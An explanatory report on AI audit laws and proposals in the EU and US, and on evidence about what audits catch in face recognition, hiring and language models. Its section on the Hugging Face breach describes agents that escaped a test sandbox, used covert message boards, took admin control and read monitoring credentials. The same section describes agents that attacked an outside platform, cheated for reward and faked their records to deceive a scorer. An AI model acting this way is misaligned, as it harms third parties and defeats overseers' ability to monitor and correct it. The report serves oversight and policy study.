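The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, lists uses that lawmakers consider high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. For nearly all of them, the provider checks its own system, which is called a first-party check. The provider reviews its quality procedures and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system. National authorities can demand the documents later.

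Biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd, are the main exception on the list. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise a notified body must assess it. Products that already need outside inspection under other EU laws still need it, and the inspectors also check the AI requirements.

The maker of the hiring tool could sell it in Europe after doing its own conformity assessment. The maker of the sepsis alert would already need a notified body to assess it, because EU medical device rules require this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A buyer who sees the EU's CE mark on both products should therefore ask who assessed each one.

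In July 2026, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed both groups of duties, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Until December 2027, a vendor that calls its hiring tool "AI Act compliant" is describing its preparation for a duty that doesn't yet apply.

General-purpose models come under separate rules. Developers must test the most capable ones, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, for large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to doing their own testing. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could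 matter a lot because few groups can test a leading model. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

The Digital Services Act regulates large online platforms, not AI specifically, but it covers the algorithms that recommend posts and select advertisements. Each platform must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit firm may not sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or take a fee that depends on the result. If the audit opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

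The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors generally concluded that platforms met most of their individual duties and fell short on some. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, one failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one faulty form could get the same opinion as a platform with ten serious failures. Readers therefore need to look at the conclusions on each duty. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating at the time. They had a reasonable legal motive for caution, but readers probably wanted to know about those duties most.

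Brown's main criticism of these audits is that each firm had to write its own criteria for the algorithms. A check that a complaint form exists is easy to repeat at another platform, but a check that a recommendation system doesn't harm teenagers' mental health is hard to repeat unless someone has defined harm and chosen a measure. The Act largely left those decisions to the platforms and their auditors.

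The audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act have not driven enforcement so far. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, came from an investigation that began before any audit report existed.

### Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the leading AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the law covers any large developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the company is based. From 1 January 2028, these developers must have an independent audit every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency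 management agency on request.

California and New York State have similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, but neither requires an audit. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and published a governance framework to match the three states' rules, so the industry doesn't appear to fear Illinois's audit requirement. That could mean OpenAI is confident of passing, or expects the audits to be undemanding. The Illinois law relies on "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for AI.

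The number of models to audit will probably grow quickly. The same summary cites a projection of about 30 models above the 10²⁶ threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer with several such models may need only one audit a year, but the auditor will have more to cover.

### California's two tiers

California took the opposite approach from Illinois. Its two laws of 9 September 2026 set rules for auditors but do not require any company to hire one. The fullest account of them is another legal summary on Mondaq.

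From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from offering, selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A university group that tests a public chatbot for its own research would probably fall outside this definition, which would spare it another obstacle to testing without the company's invitation.

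Registered auditors must follow these independence rules:

- They may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.

The strictness of the first rule depends on whether the agency counts the hope of another contract from the same client as an interest that impairs objectivity. Almost every auditor has that hope, so counting it would disqualify nearly all of them, while not counting it would exempt the most common source of pressure. The 12-month rule covers people who move from the developer to the auditor, but an auditor who hopes to work for the developer can be just as reluctant to offend it.

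Each report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would let an investigator reconstruct a bad audit after an accident. According to a pre-signing digest of the bill on CalMatters, the public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor.

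The second tier, under SB 813, is voluntary. A registered auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks can also apply for designation as an IVO, which gives it a state credential. Its clients benefit if someone sues them over harm caused by an AI model, because the fact that a company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody knows yet how much weight courts will give an audit. Giving it a lot of weight would create demand for audits, but it would also reward companies for buying the least thorough one.

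SB 813 also directs the agency to avoid duplicate work by accepting audits a company has already had under similar requirements, possibly including certification to ISO/IEC 42001. That certificate covers a company's management system and isn't evidence about any particular product, so the agency has to compare the old audit thoroughly with the new requirements. Otherwise the certificate could be used as evidence in a case about a harmful model.

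Governor Gavin Newsom brought some deadlines forward by executive order on 18 September. The agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's summary gives two dates for the opening of the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The original deadline was 1 January 2029, so the later date fits better with the summary's statement that the order moved deadlines up by about a year.

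### What California's November report recommended

The same order called for recommendations on stronger rules. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and the state released it two days later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Government Operations Agency prepared it after consulting the state's emergency services office and four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

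The main proposal would make the voluntary system compulsory. California would set baseline standards, and large developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, so regulators would see more than readers of METR's Frontier Risk Report did.

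Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists further proposals that bear on auditing:

- The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that loses its independence or its technical competence.
- The state should consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that developers no longer choose them.
- A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, a public computing service.
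- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days.
- Legal protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.

Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Assigning evaluations centrally is the most direct response and resembles the Gujarat experiment, but the report recommends only that the state consider it. The surcharge makes audits slightly more expensive, which seems counterproductive, though a developer spending billions on training would hardly notice.

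State officials could also order a developer to shut down a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger.

California's proposed system of AI licences, standards and emergency powers is not law. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Governor Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted it passed before he leaves office. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December, which leaves them very little time to examine it.

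### The White House Accord

The Accord is a one-page document that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promises four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor its models, an internal team tests whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator tests them again, and an independent board committee oversees both sets of reports.

This structure is familiar from banking and other regulated industries. But a commentary in the National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no qualifications for the auditor, no test methods and no rules on independence. The Accord also creates no penalty, names no supervising agency and doesn't require companies to publish anything. One company could fully keep its promise with a six-month investigation, and another with a short review by a friendly consultant.

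The Accord has had some effect, though it may have added little. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its four agreements with outside assessors support its commitments under the Accord, but OpenAI was already under pressure after the Hugging Face attack and had promised embedded assessors before it signed. A signatory that falsely claims in public to have had an independent audit could also face a deception case like the FTC's against IntelliVision, although the Accord doesn't mention such cases.

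### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for compulsory audits is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July. Its two kinds of check closely match the procedural and substantive reviews that auditors already distinguish.

The procedural check applies to "large" developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Each would hire an auditor every year to report whether it had substantially complied with its own published safety framework. The auditor would have a right of access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result.

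The substantive check applies to "very large" developers, which have revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. A licensed IVO would assess continuously whether the framework and the company's practices were adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally. The IVO would report at least every six months, and the deadlines after each report are short:

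| Days after the developer receives the report | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Commerce Department receives the same report |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends Commerce its response and publishes a summary with a redacted report |

The bill deals unusually well with findings that no longer hold. If an IVO learns that an earlier favourable finding is no longer true, it would have to issue a new report saying so within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's use or development.

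The criterion is much weaker. An IVO would judge whether risk mitigation is enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million, and the benefits of a popular product could easily exceed that, so read literally, the criterion would allow a danger that most people would not accept. The bill also doesn't specify how to estimate the probability. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods in its licence application. Commerce would have to approve them, which is an improvement on the Digital Services Act, but two IVOs could still apply very different standards.

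The licensing rules give auditors a stronger reason to report faults than any law now in force. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO worried about its licence would therefore tend to report problems, but the developer would still choose and pay it, which would give it a reason not to. Commerce could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

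In return, a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few organisations would audit a company whose failure could cost billions without some protection. But such broad immunity would make losing the licence almost the only penalty for a careless audit, so the system would depend on how willing Commerce is to revoke licences.

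LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to committee on the day of its introduction and no later action. If the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 without passing it, the bill lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for legislation on frontier models but calls the scope and timing uncertain, because Trump can still veto it.

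There are competing proposals. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have NIST write the safety standards and would require independent audits before a model's release. Her framework comes closest to solving the problem of criteria, if NIST can write the standards in time.

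According to BillTrack50's summary, the federal FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on developers concerning auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting. If it passed, Illinois's audits might never start. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

### The case for compulsory audits, and the case that they produce paperwork

One argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary testing depends heavily on the company's goodwill. A developer can refuse to admit an assessor, narrow the scope or withdraw quietly before publication. A legal right of access, as in the FRONTIER Act, would remove most of that power. Compulsory audits also produce a public record that critics can use. Gerchick and colleagues could expose audits built on random numbers only because New York's law had made employers publish the audits.

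Opponents can cite the same audits. The hiring law sets no pass mark, lets employers decide whether it applies and relies on complaints for enforcement. It has produced a modest number of documents, and nobody has shown that it made hiring fairer. The Digital Services Act has much larger fines and stronger rules on auditor independence, but it still left auditors to write their own criteria.

Matt O'Shaughnessy, who warned about minimal compliance, also told Jefferson Public Radio that a purely legal exercise makes it harder for assessors to win the support they need inside companies for deeper changes. An engineer who sees the auditor as an inspector rather than a colleague may answer only the questions asked and not volunteer worries. This is plausible, but it rests on experience rather than measurement. Developers with voluntary assessors also restrict which engineers may talk to them.

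A shortage of auditors could undermine a good law. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues' guidelines call for expertise in subjects from privacy to mental health and cybersecurity, and few firms have all of it. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by starting the IVO assessments only after Commerce has licensed an organisation with capacity to do them. Illinois has a fixed date, so if there aren't enough competent auditors by January 2028, developers will have to hire auditors who aren't competent.

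The best evidence on the dispute partly supports each side. Gujarat already required audits when auditors were hiding most of the violations, so the legal requirement alone did not make their reports honest. Under the same requirement, reports became much more truthful after researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked.

Under current audit laws in New York and the EU, the company still picks its own auditor. Having a central body assign auditors would meet resistance, and there are too few auditors to assign for the most advanced models. Back-checks are easier to add. A New York bias audit is arithmetic on a fixed set of records, so a second auditor with the same records could repeat it in a few days. The city could do this for a random sample of employers each year at little cost. Back-checks alone might achieve less than the whole Gujarat package, but they would at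 least have caught the random numbers.

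## What audits have caught and missed in deployed systems

A second auditor with the same records can catch a New York bias audit based on random numbers. It is much harder to establish what share of real faults AI audits catch overall, because nobody knows how many faults existed in any commercial system.

The published record is a poor guide to what audits have caught and missed. Academics may find it harder to publish a finding that a product is fair than a finding that it is biased, while companies have an incentive to publish good results and can keep bad ones private. Also, when an audit finds a fault and the developer repairs it before release, there is no harm to count, so from outside the developer looks just like one that had no fault to repair.

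Four kinds of evidence each give part of the answer.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | The share of known faults that auditors miss | Whether natural faults are as easy to find |
| A second audit of the same system | Faults that the first audit missed | Faults that both audits missed |
| Later harm | That a fault got through and mattered | How many other faults got through without visible harm |
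| Change after an audit | Whether a company repaired what the auditors found | Whether the company would have repaired it anyway |

Two audits of the same system can give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's faults. If the teams searched independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the first team probably found about two-thirds of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain undetected. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. In practice, both teams tend to miss the same difficult faults, so the number remaining is probably higher.

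### Face analysis before and after an audit

The best-known evidence of change after an audit comes from software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and reported error rates separately for lighter- and darker-skinned men and women. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men but more than 20% of the darker-skinned women.

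Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publishing. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the updated products and through those of two more companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
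| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies audited in 2017 improved within about a year, while the two newly audited companies had error rates in the range the first three had in 2017. This suggests that public audits can push companies to repair faults, and that a fault found in three products may well exist in competing products. Amazon's error rate over all the photographs was only 8.7%, so a buyer who saw just the average would not have known that the software got almost a third of one group wrong.

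The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The audited companies also knew what kind of photograph the auditors would use and may have improved more on those than on ordinary pictures. Microsoft's 1.5% amounts to about four faces. The audit nevertheless caught a fault that the companies had missed in their own testing or had tolerated.

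*Gender Shades* affected more than the five companies. It also prompted NIST to begin assessing, at the end of 2019, how face software treats different groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Buyers such as the British police were slower to react.

### The British police's face search

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, from CCTV for example, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office, the interior ministry, added the search to the Police National Database in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, using software from the German company Cognitec. It commissioned an independent test in winter 2023 and published the results in December 2025.

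*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, describes a test using photographs of 401 volunteers, among them actors, extras and police cadets. The laboratory added one custody-style picture of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, then searched for the volunteers using their other pictures. The top result was the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database, so any match was false.

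The results depended heavily on the threshold, which is how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. The table shows the share of searches that returned a false match at a threshold of 0.8.

| Group | Share of searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
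| Aged 12 to 20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30 to 41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches but missed about 8% of the people who were in the database. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. The stricter setting therefore removed the inequality in false matches but not in missed ones, although missing a suspect is a very different error from suspecting an innocent person.

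The risk from a false match falls on people whose custody photographs are in the database, not on the person in the CCTV picture. Someone in the database may be listed as a possible suspect for a crime they had nothing to do with.

The individual percentages are less precise than they look. Each volunteer supplied about ten pictures, so one woman who resembles someone in the database could produce ten false matches. The 9.9% for Black women might come from as few as six of the 60 who took part, and the 0.04% for white people represents one or two errors at most. The gap between the two groups is too large to be this kind of accident, but the percentages are too imprecise to support a claim like "more than 100 times as likely".

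The test probably also understates how often false matches occur in police work. The pictures were mostly sharp and well framed, which CCTV images often aren't. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test one, which gives every search more chances to find a stranger who looks similar.

The government's *Summary* (2025), published alongside the full report, says that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting the police used. That setting must therefore have been looser than 0.9. The summary also says that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. It omits the false-match rates, so anyone who read only the summary would have missed the 9.9%.

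The Home Office said it had bought a replacement and would start operational tests in early 2026. It said independent testers had found that the replacement could run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The police reissued their guidance, under which a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every match. The government also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't show how many false matches the human checks would have stopped.

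Other public bodies expressed more concern. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Preston, Lowe and colleagues, speaking for the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, called the bias "concerning" and "in-built" in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*.

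In the most damaging account, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the journalists Wilding and Boffey reported that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and had successfully lobbied to use one they knew was biased. The laboratory's figures show that a looser setting returns more names, which might explain why officers would prefer it. If the report is right, the audit detected the bias and the police chose the biased version anyway. An auditor can't prevent that, but a regulator who had seen the findings earlier might have objected.

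The laboratory tested software from 2020, which Cognitec has since updated several times. The results are therefore weak evidence about the company's current product, but they apply to the version the police were using, which is the one that mattered to the people in the database.

### Do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

The most direct way to check a test of a language model is to record the test's predictions, release the model and compare them with what happens. OpenAI's researchers began doing this in 2025 with "production evaluations", in which a new model rewrites the last reply in real conversations that users had with an older model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the 2026 version, which used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

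For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur, including sexual content and lying to the user about which tools the model had used. They fixed the predictions before looking at the released model's figures, although they had changed part of the method after its release. They compared the results with two simpler forecasts, one based on prompts that had caused trouble before and the other assuming that the rates would match the previous model's.

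| Comparison | Result for the simulation |
|---|---|
| Predicting whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common, where its rate changed by at least half | Right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for the troublesome prompts |
| Estimating rates of forbidden content in GPT-5.4 | Closer than the troublesome prompts in 6 of 9 categories |
| Estimating all rates in GPT-5.4 | Closer than "no change" in 11 of 20 categories |
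| Estimating the GPT-5.4 rates that changed by at least half | Closer than "no change" in 8 of 11 categories |

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues report that its predictions of exact rates were barely better than assuming no change, and no better on the measure they had chosen in advance. Such a forecast is still useful if it warns when something is about to get much worse, which a forecast of no change can never do.

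The largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the tools behaved. They estimate that without those differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

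The method's main success involves the same habit, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found the habit, so the search could have caught it before release. But this test was done after the fact and covered only one fairly common behaviour.

Three limits matter to anyone who wants to rely on such forecasts:

- The same AI graders labelled both the predicted and the real misbehaviour. If the graders don't recognise some kind of deception, both figures will be too low and they'll agree with each other.
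- The main study left out business customers, programming tools, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't agreed to share their data.
- Rare failures escape. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

OpenAI's staff made the forecasts, ran the checks and wrote the paper, so no outsider has confirmed the figures. But outsiders could apply the method to public data. When the researchers used WildChat, a collection of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. An auditor without access to a company's records could get a rough idea of which of two models misbehaves more.

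The simulation also looked more natural than ordinary tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones.

Agents that work for hours with many tools are harder to simulate, because their actions change files and websites. Williams and colleagues had some success simulating them from 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a programming agent. When a second model imitated the tools, a judge model could hardly tell simulated runs from real ones. But this method covers only situations found in past use, and OpenAI's most serious failure of 2026 happened in its own testing.

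### The warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so the score would reflect the models' full ability. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

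OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes earlier signs. Most of them involved Artifactory, a program that let the agents download software packages without internet access.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 May | During training, agents began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory | Nobody intended or noticed this channel at first |
| About 26 May | Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team saw an agent using the notes and others going online without permission | The leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the notes in early July |
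| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 4 and 5 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' activity, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known flaws and restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents found a new flaw, built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | The first relevant alert came on 19 July |

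Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including login details for its security monitoring tool. An agent with those details might have been able to interfere with the monitoring meant to detect it.

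The existing tests measured what models could do far better than how they behaved. ExploitGym measured how well a model could hack a permitted target. OpenAI did not build a test of how often models attack the test's own infrastructure until after the breach. It found that this behaviour could become more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but the models that caused the breach were running without those instructions and software.

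The training had also rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent managed to read the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the breach. A check of the training records in May could have found this, but testing how well the finished model scored on hacking would not have.

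### What the outside inquiry found

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of which lacked a small part. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

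Both sides agreed on seven questions, the last of which OpenAI had requested.

| Question | Answer | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Other models may have played a small part |
| What were their instructions? | To use one specified flaw, with a warning that other approaches would fail | Whether agents treated messages from other agents as instructions |
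| What happened, in what order? | The main message board began on 8 July, agents found working Hugging Face logins on 10 July, and the attack began on 11 July | Why many of the agents stopped at once on 12 July |
| What was their reasoning? | They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and joined in although they recognised that the attack was out of bounds | AI summaries may have made the reasoning sound better than it was |
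| Did they hide their actions? | At least 20% showed interest in altering their records, and about 7% did so in small tests | Skilful tampering might leave no sign |
| Did they cooperate? | About 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | Some messages went through other channels |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat | How the tendency arose in training |

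ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which was unintentional. The agents worked out how to generate the secret code that proved success, but believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They went to great lengths to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check.

METR and OpenAI disagree on at least two points. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mostly looking for information about the scorer, because many were already sure their tasks had no solution. OpenAI also says that none of the tampering it saw affected the records its graders and monitors use, whereas METR found at least 96 transcripts with faked results. The two may have looked at different sets of records. Neither report settles this,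 since METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

### What the inquiry could not establish

The inquiry's agreed scope left out some of the questions that matter most to the public, including how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the intrusion went, whether the planned repairs would work and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It also left out the events of May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

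The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check the developer's remedies, and that this could take weeks or months.

The investigators' findings also depended on which records they received. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They received a broader set only on the third visit, after they had pointed out the gaps, and it led them to revise their report substantially. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' plan, but it was part of an agent's name. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. A report from that visit would have been less complete, and readers would have had no way to know how much was missing.

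Most of the transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, often running to millions of words or word fragments, so they used AI agents to find patterns and pick out passages. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with some errors. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of records. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, called the agents' output "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones.

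The agents that read the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR found that they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record they read. One described a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but doesn't think it would necessarily have noticed it. Another developer's model would have been a better choice for at least part of the work, because its errors would be less likely to match those of the agents it was judging.

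Even so, the inquiry established a lot in six days. Its counts of agents and messages are probably close to right, since the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that the records, which had gaps, captured a bit over 90% of it. The inquiry's statements about motives are weaker because they depend more on AI summaries. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about wording and redaction.

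Without the invitation, there might have been no outside account. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach didn't trigger a mandatory report under California's frontier AI law, which requires reports only of critical safety incidents, defined narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators about more than 80. It also alleges that in September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped again and the training run continued for two hours after the company's systems detected the escape. No court has tested these claims. If the figures are correct, the public reports left out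 about two-thirds of the incidents.

### Systems that passed and then failed

The most serious audit failure occurs when auditors approve a system that later harms people. Proving such a failure requires a published audit, evidence of harm, and proof that the auditors examined the version that caused the harm. In several AI cases, only some of this evidence exists.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model based on the company's own figures. No independent auditor had approved the model, and outside tests later found it much less accurate. Those tests measured missed cases, not deaths. In the British police case, the laboratory counted wrong names on lists but did not look for wrongful arrests. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the prototype did not undergo a release audit.

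GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied the other 5% of the agents, comes closest to a clean example, but isn't one either. In METR's tests in June, it cheated unusually often, but so openly that METR thought OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour too. A few weeks later, the model took part in a real attack that OpenAI didn't connect to its own agents for more than a week. METR had found the right warning sign but was probably too optimistic about the monitoring. However, METR was measuring the model's ability, had called its own result unreliable, and never certified the model as safe.

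The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2017. New software on the aircraft could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and some of the officials who reviewed the aircraft knew only about the weaker version. AI auditors can make the same mistake if they don't record the exact version they tested and check for later changes.

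### How often audits find each kind of harm

| Type of harm | How often audits found it | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face software that makes more errors for some groups | In all five products tested by Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji, and in the British police's software | Repeated audits on the same photographs, and a test by the National Physical Laboratory | Strong for these products, but nobody knows how many faulty ones escaped testing |
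| Breaches of the hiring-audit law | New York City found 1 case among 32 companies, and the state Comptroller found at least 17 possible ones | A second review of the same companies | Fairly strong that the city missed some, though the law's definitions are loose |
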